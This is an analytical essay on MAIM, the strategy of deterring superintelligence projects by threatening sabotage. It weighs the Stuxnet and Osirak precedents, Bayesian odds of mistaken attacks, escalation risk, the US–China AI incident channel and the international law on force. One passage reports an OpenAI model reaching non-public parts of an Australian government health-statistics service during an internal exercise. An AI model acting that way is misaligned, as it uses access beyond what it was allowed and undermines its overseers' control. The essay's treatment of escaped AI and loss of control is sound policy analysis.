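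In the delay model, losing 11 per cent of the chips would cost a project with six months of work left about three weeks. Iran lost more time than that on some of its machines because, as a precaution, it shut down many groups of centrifuges for months. The shutdown probably also limited the damage. According to a later report by the same institute, quoted in the Iran Times, Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow the plant's expansion. But Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing without delay.

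Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, argued that the complexity of the Stuxnet operation suggested that cyberattacks were harder, and defense more feasible, than people generally assumed. Lindsay concluded that such weapons slightly increase the power of stronger states over weaker ones, whereas many people had taken Stuxnet as proof that software could let weak states cripple strong ones. These findings are discouraging for a strategy in which the United States and China, two strong states, must be able to stop each other's best-funded projects.

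We can't tell from one operation against one plant how well sabotage would work against AI. A large AI project may be easier to disrupt in some ways, since security at most AI companies is still lax. But MIRI notes that an attacker would face different kinds of hardware under different operators, who could switch machines off before the damage spread, and it expects an attack to cause a slowdown at most.

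### Osirak and other raids on nuclear sites

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq, before it began operating. The raid is the favourite example of people who think one strike can stop a weapons programme. Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak credited it with delaying Iraq's programme by up to 15 years.

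Reiter disputes this because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium, the bomb material that Iraq wanted from it. Israel estimated that Osirak could produce 8 kilograms a year, but the French estimate was 4 and Iraq's was 2. An advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Shortly after the raid, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to get enough for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection. French technicians also worked at the site continuously, and France could have cut off the fuel if they had caught Iraq diverting plutonium. The raid could hardly have delayed a bomb by 15 years if the reactor was never going to produce one quickly. An attacker can make the same mistake with AI by destroying a data centre that the dangerous project didn't need.

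Iraq's response to the raid is more worrying. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Reiter thinks the raid changed Saddam Hussein's aims less, because Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons before 1981. But he too believes that it drove the work into secrecy and may have strengthened Saddam's commitment.

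Reiter recounts a reasonable defense of the raid by Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official. Pollack argued that even a limited delay was enough, because Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the Gulf War in 1991. International sanctions and inspections then kept it from getting one. On this view, the delay was valuable because of the events that followed, but nobody in 1981 could have planned on Iraq invading Kuwait and losing a war. A government that attacks an AI project would need something more dependable to follow the delay.

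The wider record is also mixed. In *Attacking the Atom*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme and that wartime attacks did less, partly because they often missed. These findings rest on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, one on Osirak and one on a Syrian reactor in 2007. The study also predates the strikes on Iran that began in 2025.

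The individual cases suggest when an attack buys more time:

- **Concentration.** Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one essential site. Even that didn't guarantee a long delay. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes that Allied bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1943, which the Allies considered the main bottleneck in Germany's nuclear programme, and set back production by only a few months.
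- **Knowledge of the sites.** Some Iraqi facilities survived the 1991 war because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were.
- **Foreign suppliers.** France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak raid. In the delay model, losing a supplier makes R longer.
- **Skilled people.** Fuhrmann and Kreps expected Iran to rebuild fairly quickly because it had the expertise to do so.

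The United States and China have plenty of skilled people and many sites, so they resemble Iran much more than Iraq in 1981. Their dependence on a few makers of advanced chips helps an attacker if those makers refuse to replace the destroyed chips. Inspections would help an attacker locate the sites. Under MIRI's agreement, for instance, each government would have a register of the other's large clusters, which could raise the share of chips that an attack reached.

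The target's stage of development also matters. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state at an early stage may decide after a raid that its programme is no longer worth pursuing. A state with advanced technology recovers faster, and has more invested and more reason to want protection from the next raid, so an attack may speed up its programme. Both leading AI powers are advanced. Private companies now do most of the American work, and a foreign strike could easily turn it into a secret military programme with a much larger budget.

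### Exercises and forecasts

Nobody has fought over AI yet, so some analysts use tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis as governments and companies. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides continued at a slower pace. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says its author had not yet encountered a scenario in which even unrestricted spying, cyberattacks or missile strikes halted AI development.

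MIRI admits that the sample is small. The organisers of an exercise also have to decide how much damage an attack does, so the results can't show whether real sabotage would work. They are better evidence about how people respond to it. The players could have stopped or negotiated after being sabotaged, but usually chose to carry on.

Delaney gives personal estimates, assuming that the United States is ahead. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply a 42 per cent chance that China causes such a delay, and about a 25 per cent chance that it does so and the United States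 then backs down.

### When a delay is enough

Deterrence by denial works best when an attempt looks almost certain to fail. If sabotage only delays the project, MIRI doubts it would discourage a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears being dominated. The saboteur would then have to rely on deterrence by punishment instead.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that a state has little to lose by going ahead, and the delay model strengthens this objection. A state that stops voluntarily gives up its superintelligence, whereas one that carries on and loses 90 per cent of its chips could still have it in 17 months instead of six. But the objection leaves out how the rival responds. If stopping persuades the rival to stop too, the state gains some security that it would not get by carrying on.

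Hendrycks and Khoja reply that slowing a project and signalling alarm are useful enough. But having to protect itself may slow a project only a little. If it diverted a fifth of its resources to protection, its last six months of work would take seven and a half months.

That reply is enough if governments are already negotiating and need a few more months. But the delay it describes falls well short of the "some years" for which Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM could hold off superintelligence. If each strike destroyed 90 per cent of the chips and the owner rebuilt within a year, a three-year delay would take four strikes. The owner would be better prepared each time, and retaliation would become more likely.

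A short delay is most valuable to a rival with a project of its own. If China were six months behind and set the American project back by 11 months, it would take the lead. An international body, or a state that had really stopped its own work, would gain nothing from a change in which project leads. It would benefit only if the extra time produced an agreement or better safety methods. So a state can have a strong motive for sabotage even when the sabotage would do very little to prevent superintelligence.

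### If only missiles are left

Better security could remove milder options such as hacking and covert sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large state-backed projects to protect themselves much better than AI companies do now, partly by using AI to find and fix software flaws. If hackers and saboteurs could no longer do enough damage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, a situation the two call dangerously unstable. Even if only some rivals lost the milder options, those rivals might see missile strikes as their only way to survive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks have rarely had a severe effect even in wars between capable states, so the milder options may already be weaker than MAIM assumes.

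Delaney concludes that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, because a rival that can see and disrupt a project by hacking is less likely to bomb it. Mazarr would instead hide, disperse and harden the American AI industry so that nobody could expect to gain by attacking it. In the delay model, his approach lowers f and shortens R. It would probably make a first strike less tempting, but it would also remove the means of stopping a project that was about to lose control of its AI.

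A government whose only remaining means of sabotage is a missile strike might also decide not to act, and the threat would then have failed without a war. Inspections and joint off switches don't depend on a project being poorly secured. But rivals would have to agree on them while milder forms of sabotage still work, because a state that has protected itself against everything except missiles has much less reason to let inspectors in.

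## Estimating the risk of a mistaken or escalating attack

Even an attack that buys useful time can be a disaster if the target turns out to be harmless or the victim hits back hard. A government can weigh these risks with a simple rule. Let q be the probability that a suspected project is forbidden, L the loss that an attack would avert if it is, and C the expected cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile only if

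qL > C, or q > C/L.

If L is ten times C, for example, q has to exceed 10 per cent. L includes only the harm that the attack prevents, so it is smaller when an attack merely postpones superintelligence. C includes harm to bystanders and the expected harm from retaliation.

### What an alarm is worth

In the earlier example of a suspected Chinese site, American officials began with a 10 per cent chance of a breach. Suppose instead that only 5 per cent of suspicious projects are forbidden. The intelligence agencies are as accurate as before, so they raise an alarm about 80 per cent of forbidden projects and, wrongly, about 10 per cent of permitted ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is right:

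q = (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

So q, the chance that an alarm indicates a forbidden project, is only 30 per cent, because permitted projects are so much more common. If the agencies cut their false alarm rate to 1 per cent, q would rise to 81 per cent. Catching every forbidden project without reducing false alarms would raise it only to 34 per cent. A government that wants to avoid bombing the wrong building should therefore put most of its effort into ruling out innocent explanations.

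A frightened government may still attack when the probability that a project is prohibited is 30 per cent, since the rule allows an attack at that probability if L is more than about 3.4 times C. If L is more than 20 times C, the initial probability of 5 per cent is enough, and under the rule the government should attack without waiting for an alarm. It would then have to attack every suspicious project, even though 19 out of 20 were permitted. Leaders who estimate L to be this high should check whether they have underestimated C.

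The government can also use the rule to choose a response. Suppose an air strike causes the attacker a loss of 60 and averts a loss of 90 if the project is forbidden, while a chip embargo causes a loss of 5 and averts a loss of 20. The strike is worthwhile only if q exceeds 67 per cent, and the embargo only if q exceeds 25 per cent. After the 30 per cent alarm, the government should therefore impose the embargo and hold back the strike. At 81 per cent, the strike has a slightly higher expected net benefit than the embargo.

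Waiting for better evidence is often the best choice. Suppose again that L is ten times C, and that inspectors could establish within a month whether a suspected project is forbidden. If the probability that it is forbidden is 30 per cent, the government should wait unless a forbidden project would have more than a 26 per cent chance of finishing in that month. If the probability is 81 per cent, that threshold falls to about 3 per cent.

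### Three rivals watching one project

Mistaken attacks become more likely when several rivals can each act alone. If each of three rivals has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly attacking a permitted project, the chance that at least one will attack is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can act without the others, the member with the most extreme judgement decides for all, even if everyone means well.

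The table combines this with the earlier figures, in which 5 per cent of projects are forbidden and each state recognises 80 per cent of those.

| Who has to raise the alarm | Chance of attack on a permitted project | Chance of attack on a forbidden project | Chance that an attack hits a forbidden project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, with no others watching | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| Any one of three states | 27% | 99% | 16% |
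| Any two of three states | 3% | 90% | 63% |
| All three states | 0.1% | 51% | 96% |

Deterrence works better the more a state's compliance protects it from attack. Compliance lowers the chance of an attack by 72 percentage points when any one of three rivals may attack, and by 87 points when two have to agree. Requiring two to agree also lowers expected losses overall, unless L is more than about 49 times C. A government that expects a missed project to cause human extinction might well think the ratio is that high.

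A state can correct for part of the curse by itself. If it has raised an alarm but knows that two equally capable rivals have examined the project and seen nothing wrong, q falls from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. In practice, this is hard to know, because a rival might keep quiet in the hope that another state will take the risk of attacking, and intelligence agencies rarely tell their rivals what they looked for and failed to find.

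### Fifteen votes and one dossier

On a council of 15, like the one in MIRI's September treaty, eight members would have to make the same mistake to wrongly condemn a permitted project. If each erred independently 10 per cent of the time, this would happen in about one in 30,000 cases, but a real council would err far more often.

One reason is that members would mostly rely on the same evidence. Few countries have good spy satellites or agents inside AI companies, so most members would depend on dossiers from the United States or China. If these dossiers misled every member 5 per cent of the time, the council would be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, however many members it had. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. Governments that repeated the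 claims added no evidence.

Politics would also make the council's findings less accurate, because members vote with allies and with countries that give them aid. Suppose six of the 15 always side with the accuser. A wrongful finding then requires only two of the other nine to be wrong, and the chance of one rises to 23 per cent. If six always protect the accused, the council can act on a real breach only when at least eight of the other nine recognise it. It would then act on only 44 per cent of real breaches, compared with more than 99 per cent if everyone voted honestly and independently.

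A central body reduces mistakes mainly by sending its own inspectors to gather new evidence, and much less by having its members vote. It also needs to decide quickly. If a forbidden project has a 10 per cent chance of finishing each month, a council that takes two months to decide will let 19 per cent of such projects finish first.

A wrong finding by a central body could do more harm than one government's error. Every member would have to cut off the accused country, and no higher body could overturn the decision. Governments committed to the finding may also be slow to accept evidence against it.

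The body also would not end the unilateralist's curse unless states accepted its rulings. If each of the three rivals in the earlier example ignored a ruling against attacking one time in five, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall from 27 to about 6 per cent. That is a large improvement, but it depends on powerful states waiting for a ruling while they believe they are in danger.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

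In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the United States nearly acted against China on false intelligence. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The false intelligence was a report, circulated in the US military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

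*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what four people familiar with the episode told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials checked the underlying intelligence and halted the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

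The four sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. One source said the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a column for The Intercept, argues that it could have led to human extinction. For boarding one ship to lead to extinction, many more people would have had to make bad decisions. But a fight on board could certainly have started a crisis between two nuclear powers.

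The error shows how checks for a rare offence can produce mostly false alarms. If one such ship in 1,000 carried parts for nuclear weapons, and the chatbot recognised 80 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, only 7 per cent of its warnings would have been correct. The report's familiar format hid this weakness. If several commanders had read the report and agreed to the boarding, their agreement would have been no stronger evidence than the council votes based on one dossier, because they would all have relied on the same report.

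People made every decision, so having a human involved was not enough. The mistake came to light because someone went back to the original intelligence. A boarding party could also have discovered it by inspecting the cargo, but a missile strike on a data centre would leave no similar chance to catch a mistake.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A government can also have a reason to attack when its information is accurate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and a peaceful deal could leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future power.

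An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with AI. Two states are dividing benefits worth 100, of which 10 will arrive before the leader has superintelligence and 90 afterwards. The follower has an even chance of winning a war now, and the winner would take everything. Each side would lose 20 in the fighting, so war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. If the follower waits, it expects to get nothing once the leader has superintelligence, so the leader can offer it at most the 10 available now. That is less than the 30 it expects from war, so the follower attacks.

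Both sides would do better if the leader could commit to handing over 40 later. The follower would get 40 instead of 30, and the leader would get 60 instead of 30. But nobody could enforce that promise against a state with superintelligence, and a leader that lost control of its AI couldn't keep it even if it meant to.

This motive depends on a large shift in power. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, the follower's weapons might still guarantee it a share worth at least 30, so it would have no reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI may keep advancing without a sudden jump, which would prevent any country from gaining a large lead. In a comment under their article, a defender of MAIM agrees that a small gap would give states less reason to sabotage, but warns that faster development could turn a lead of a few months into a large difference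 in capability.

In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the state can hide the investment, it is tempted to finish the weapon in secret, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

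Debs and Monteiro's model supports the case for inspections but is less favourable to MAIM's other main measure, keeping AI projects easy to sabotage. They found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against countries that are not arming. The decision rule gives the same result, because effective sabotage raises L and so lowers the q at which an attack is worthwhile.

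Time pressure makes governments even more tempted to act on weak evidence. A government might safely wait a month for inspectors at the start of a project, but near the end it may not be able to wait a day. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their rivals' best models. Russia's nuclear arsenal makes this a serious danger, and a deal between the United States and China alone wouldn't remove it.

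The same defender of MAIM counts stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. Theft is much less likely to cause a war than a missile strike, and it could reassure a trailing state that fears domination. But it would also give a second government a dangerous AI, so it would not address the fear of losing control of the AI.

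### How far retaliation could go

If an attack would lead to nuclear war only after four further steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of following the one before, the risk of nuclear war would be about 6 per cent. If each step had a 20 per cent chance, the risk would be 0.16 per cent. In the delay model, holding up a project for three years took four strikes. If each strike carried the 6 per cent risk, the four together would carry a 23 per cent risk of nuclear war.

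This risk belongs in C. If a government considers nuclear war five times as bad as domination by its rival, and a strike would completely prevent that domination, q has to exceed 31 per cent at the higher figure, even without the strike's other costs. The 30 per cent alarm would then not justify a strike. At the lower figure, q would have to exceed only 0.8 per cent, again without the other costs.

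Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Nuclear powers have hacked one another for decades without going to war, so the lower figure is plausible for covert sabotage. Missile strikes between them are much rarer. India and Pakistan exchanged missile strikes in May 2025 and stopped short of nuclear war, but neither was trying to prevent the other from gaining permanent dominance.

Each side could also misread what the other was doing. In *Escalation through Entanglement*, James Acton (2018) warned that an attack on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces could start an unintended nuclear war. A data centre that also supported military communications would pose this danger. China might strike it only to stop a training run, but American officers might think the strike was meant to disable their communications before a larger attack.

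The victim would face the same statistical problem as the attacker. Suppose sabotage causes 2 per cent of serious training failures, and investigators recognise 90 per cent of these cases but wrongly blame sabotage for 5 per cent of other failures. Their reports of sabotage would then be right only 27 per cent of the time. Even when they are right, they may not know who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, imagine an attack by a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

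Threats can also fail because of misunderstanding. Wildeford and Delaney worry that the United States could mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff. China would then have to back down or carry out an attack it had hoped to avoid.

### Is MAIM or the race to blame?

Critics count these dangers against MAIM. Rehman and colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and Arnold warns of sudden advances that surprise governments. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence for both, and for the dangers of poor visibility. In their view, inspections, a known escalation ladder and talks about red lines would make attacks less likely than in an uncontrolled race.

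They are probably right about the full version of MAIM, with inspections. The minimal version protects much less against error, and public threats add another danger. A government that has promised to sabotage forbidden projects may act on an alarm that has only a 30 per cent chance of being right, because doing nothing would make its next threat less credible. Showing that MAIM is better than an uncontrolled race is also easier than showing that it is better than a halt or an inspection agreement that both countries reach without threatening each other.

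Hendrycks and Khoja also object when Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. This is a reasonable answer if the project really is a bid for dominance, but not if a government has destroyed a permitted data centre by mistake.

Successful deterrence would make such mistakes harder to avoid. If the threat of sabotage reduced the share of forbidden projects from 5 to 1 per cent, only 7 per cent of alarms would be correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would then mostly hit rivals that had complied. As deterrence improved, it would therefore need stronger evidence before attacking, and its intelligence agencies would have to seek that evidence in cases where there was usually no forbidden project.

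### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments announced the agreement after a three-day summit in Washington, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

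The channel could help after an accident. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients. If a model got into a Chinese military network the same way, Beijing might reasonably suspect an American attack, and a quick warning through the channel could prevent retaliation.

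A warning would be most convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything, because a saboteur would be unlikely to reveal its own attack. Once the victim had complained, a guilty government would claim an accident as readily as an innocent one, so proving the claim would take stronger evidence, such as activity logs or proof that the developer had shut the model down.

Progress after the summit was slow. On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still hoped to build the channel with China and exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after an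 alert. The article also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Earlier that week the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

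Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The rule is sensible but would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship, because people were already in charge of that operation. A shared rule that someone must check the original evidence before using force would address that failure more directly. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders will meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could also decide there who will answer the incident channel and what each side must report.

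## Finding a legal basis for force

A government that has checked its evidence and still wants to attack an AI project will ask its lawyers whether an attack would be legal. No court could stop the United States or China from attacking, but legality still matters because allies may refuse to lend their bases for an unlawful strike, and a state that suffers an unlawful armed attack gains a legal right to hit back.

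### The ban on force and on threats

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. Lawyers recognise two exceptions: self-defence and force authorised by the Security Council.

The ban on threats is a problem for MAIM, which relies on them. According to *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*, a legal commentary, a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. The commentary does not count a general policy of deterrence as a threat, because such a policy isn't aimed at any particular state. Some governments disagree, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to rule on the question. But telling a named state that you will attack it unless it stops some activity is clearly a threat. So if Washington made its red line clearer by telling Beijing exactly which AI work would lead to a missile strike, it would weaken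 its own legal position.

### When sabotage counts as force

In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the Court separated armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their "scale and effects". The commentary uses the same test to decide whether an act is a use of force at all. Injuring people or destroying property nearly always qualifies, and economic pressure does not. Cyber operations that break nothing are harder to classify. The commentary suggests that disabling a nuclear command system for a few minutes might not count as force, but a longer shutdown probably would. The table applies this reasoning to AI projects.

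| Action | Is it force? | Legal basis needed in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a project | No | None, as international law does not generally prohibit spying |
| Refusing to sell chips | No | None, unless a trade agreement forbids the refusal |
| Spoiling a training run without damaging hardware | Probably not, if work soon resumes | Countermeasures or a plea of necessity |
| Taking a large data centre offline for weeks | Lawyers would disagree | Self-defence or Council approval, if it is force |
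| Destroying chips with malware or missiles | Yes | Self-defence or Council approval |

Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, belongs in the last row. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, says its experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack.

The answer to that second question determines how the victim may respond. The Court and the commentary hold that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that only an armed attack entitles the victim to use force in self-defence. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force gives the victim that right. If Chinese malware destroyed chips in an American data centre, Washington might therefore believe it could lawfully respond with missiles, while Beijing believed such a response would be unlawful. Governments that want a shared escalation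 ladder should discuss this disagreement first.

Repeated sabotage is riskier for the saboteur because, according to the commentary, a series of related attacks can add up to an armed attack even if none would qualify alone. The commentary also classes disabling important parts of a state's nuclear command system as an armed attack, even if nothing breaks. A saboteur could do this by accident if the data centre also served nuclear forces.

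### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that becomes lawful as a response to another state's earlier wrong. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main conditions in 2001. The response must be proportionate, avoid force and aim to make the wrongdoer comply. It should be reversible where possible, and the injured state should usually demand compliance first. Pausing a rival's training run might meet these conditions, but secretly corrupting the model probably would not.

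Under MAIM, it is hard to identify an earlier wrong that would justify sabotage. In the Nicaragua case, the Court said that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. The same reasoning would leave a state free to build superintelligence unless it had agreed not to. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have duties to address such risks, because the precautionary principle, which calls for action against grave dangers before the evidence is complete, has become established in human rights law. If so, a government that let its companies race without safeguards might already be in breach. But a duty to regulate AI is much vaguer than a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and few governments would accept sabotage as the penalty for regulating badly.

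A treaty like MIRI's would remove most of this doubt. A member that carried out a banned training run would be breaking a promise to the other members, which could then respond with measures short of force. This is probably the most useful legal effect of a hybrid design, since it provides a legal basis for the milder sabotage whose legality is unclear under MAIM.

A state can also plead necessity, even if no other state has wronged it first. It must show that breaking its obligations was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A government that briefly shut down a foreign data centre to contain an escaping AI would have a decent argument. However, most lawyers think necessity can't excuse the use of force.

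### Self-defence before an attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Whether a state may use force before an attack is an old dispute. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels. In the correspondence that followed, the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no time for deliberation".

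The international lawyer Milanovic told Middle East Eye that virtually all states reject preventive self-defence against long-term or hypothetical threats. Some, especially in the Global South, also reject self-defence against an imminent attack. Bethlehem's *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense* quotes a 2004 statement by the British attorney general that force is lawful against an imminent attack but not against "a threat that is more remote".

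The commentary favours a test of imminence that doesn't require an attack to be minutes away. Under this test, a state may act in its last window of opportunity, provided the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack. Suppose a government has threatened its neighbour with a nuclear strike and starts moving warheads from deep storage to a missile base. The neighbour may attack the convoy if it reasonably believes it will get no later chance. The other state's possession of nuclear weapons and a published doctrine for using them would not be enough to justify an attack.

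MIRI's drafts justify force as self-defence. Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 and say that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action, and the September treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes the same claim. Parts of the law support this argument. Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, lists factors for judging imminence that include the probable scale of the harm and whether there will be a later chance to act that would cause less damage. He wrote the list with terrorists in mind, but both factors would favour early action against a project that could soon become unstoppable.

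The argument's weak point is that it requires somebody to be planning an armed attack. If China had announced that it would use a finished superintelligence to disarm American nuclear forces, the United States could plausibly argue that stopping the training run was its last chance to prevent the attack. If China were only training a very capable model, the argument would fail for the same reason that a country's possession of nuclear weapons does not justify attacking it.

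The fear of losing control fits the law of self-defence even less well, although it is MIRI's main reason for a ban. Developers who lose control of an AI by accident do not intend to attack anyone. A government might compare an escaped AI to an armed group operating from foreign soil. But lawyers disagree about whether such a group can commit an armed attack without a state behind it, and the host state must normally get a chance to stop the group before another state uses force. Nobody has tested the comparison, and it would apply only once the AI was attacking or about to attack.

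The drafts also set a lower standard of evidence than Bethlehem does. He requires a conclusion supported "with a high degree of confidence" by all reasonably available information, whereas Article XII requires "credible evidence". Intelligence warnings that were right only 30 per cent of the time would fail Bethlehem's standard but might meet MIRI's.

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for their clause, but these mostly show that states do such things, not that the law allows them. Security Council sanctions on Iran rested on the Council's own powers. The reported makers of Stuxnet never publicly defended it as lawful. A covert saboteur would struggle to claim self-defence, because Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Council immediately. Failing to report would not by itself make the sabotage unlawful, but the saboteur could not publicly claim self-defence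 without admitting responsibility.

The United States defended its June 2025 strikes on Iran, which look like the best precedent, with an argument that would not cover a peacetime strike on a Chinese data centre. In a memorandum reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, the US State Department argues that the United States was defending Israel, which was already in an armed conflict with Iran.

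The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) defends the attack as pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat. More than 100 international law experts called it a clear violation of the UN Charter in a letter reproduced in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*. The legal scholars Shany and Cohen noted in Just Security that the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, which made the nuclear threat less imminent and the new operation harder to justify. The same problem would arise with AI, because delaying a project for years might take several strikes, and each successful strike would weaken the legal case for the next.

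### Resolution 487

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the closest precedent for bombing a technology before it becomes a weapon. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, but twelve days later the UN Security Council strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter". *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)* passed by 15 votes to none, and the United States, Israel's main ally, voted for it. The Council also recognised every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. A government whose data centre had been attacked could make much the same arguments.

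The resolution is strong evidence of what governments thought the law was, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel. The Council did not condemn Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor in 2007. The earlier resolution passed only because Israel has no veto and the United States did not use its own. If the United States or China bombed the other's data centre, the attacker could veto any resolution condemning the attack.

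### Action through the Security Council

Chapter VII of the UN Charter provides a much stronger legal basis. Once the Security Council finds that something threatens or has broken the peace, or that a state has committed aggression, it can order sanctions. If it considers sanctions inadequate, it can authorise force without trying them first, even if no attack is imminent. In 2004 the Council declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to the peace, and it could do the same for superintelligence.

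A central authority that acted through the Council would therefore have a full legal basis for force, even if the force was preventive and the target country had never joined an AI treaty. Council decisions bind every UN member, and Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in other agreements. The veto is again the obstacle. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member could veto force against itself.

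Setting up a new body outside the Council would not solve this. Article 53 forbids enforcement action by regional organisations without the Council's authorisation, and the commentary applies the rule to any group of states, wherever its members are. A consortium with its own army would need the same permission as a single country. It would also need permission to impose sanctions, on the commentary's reading, although the European Union often imposes them without asking.

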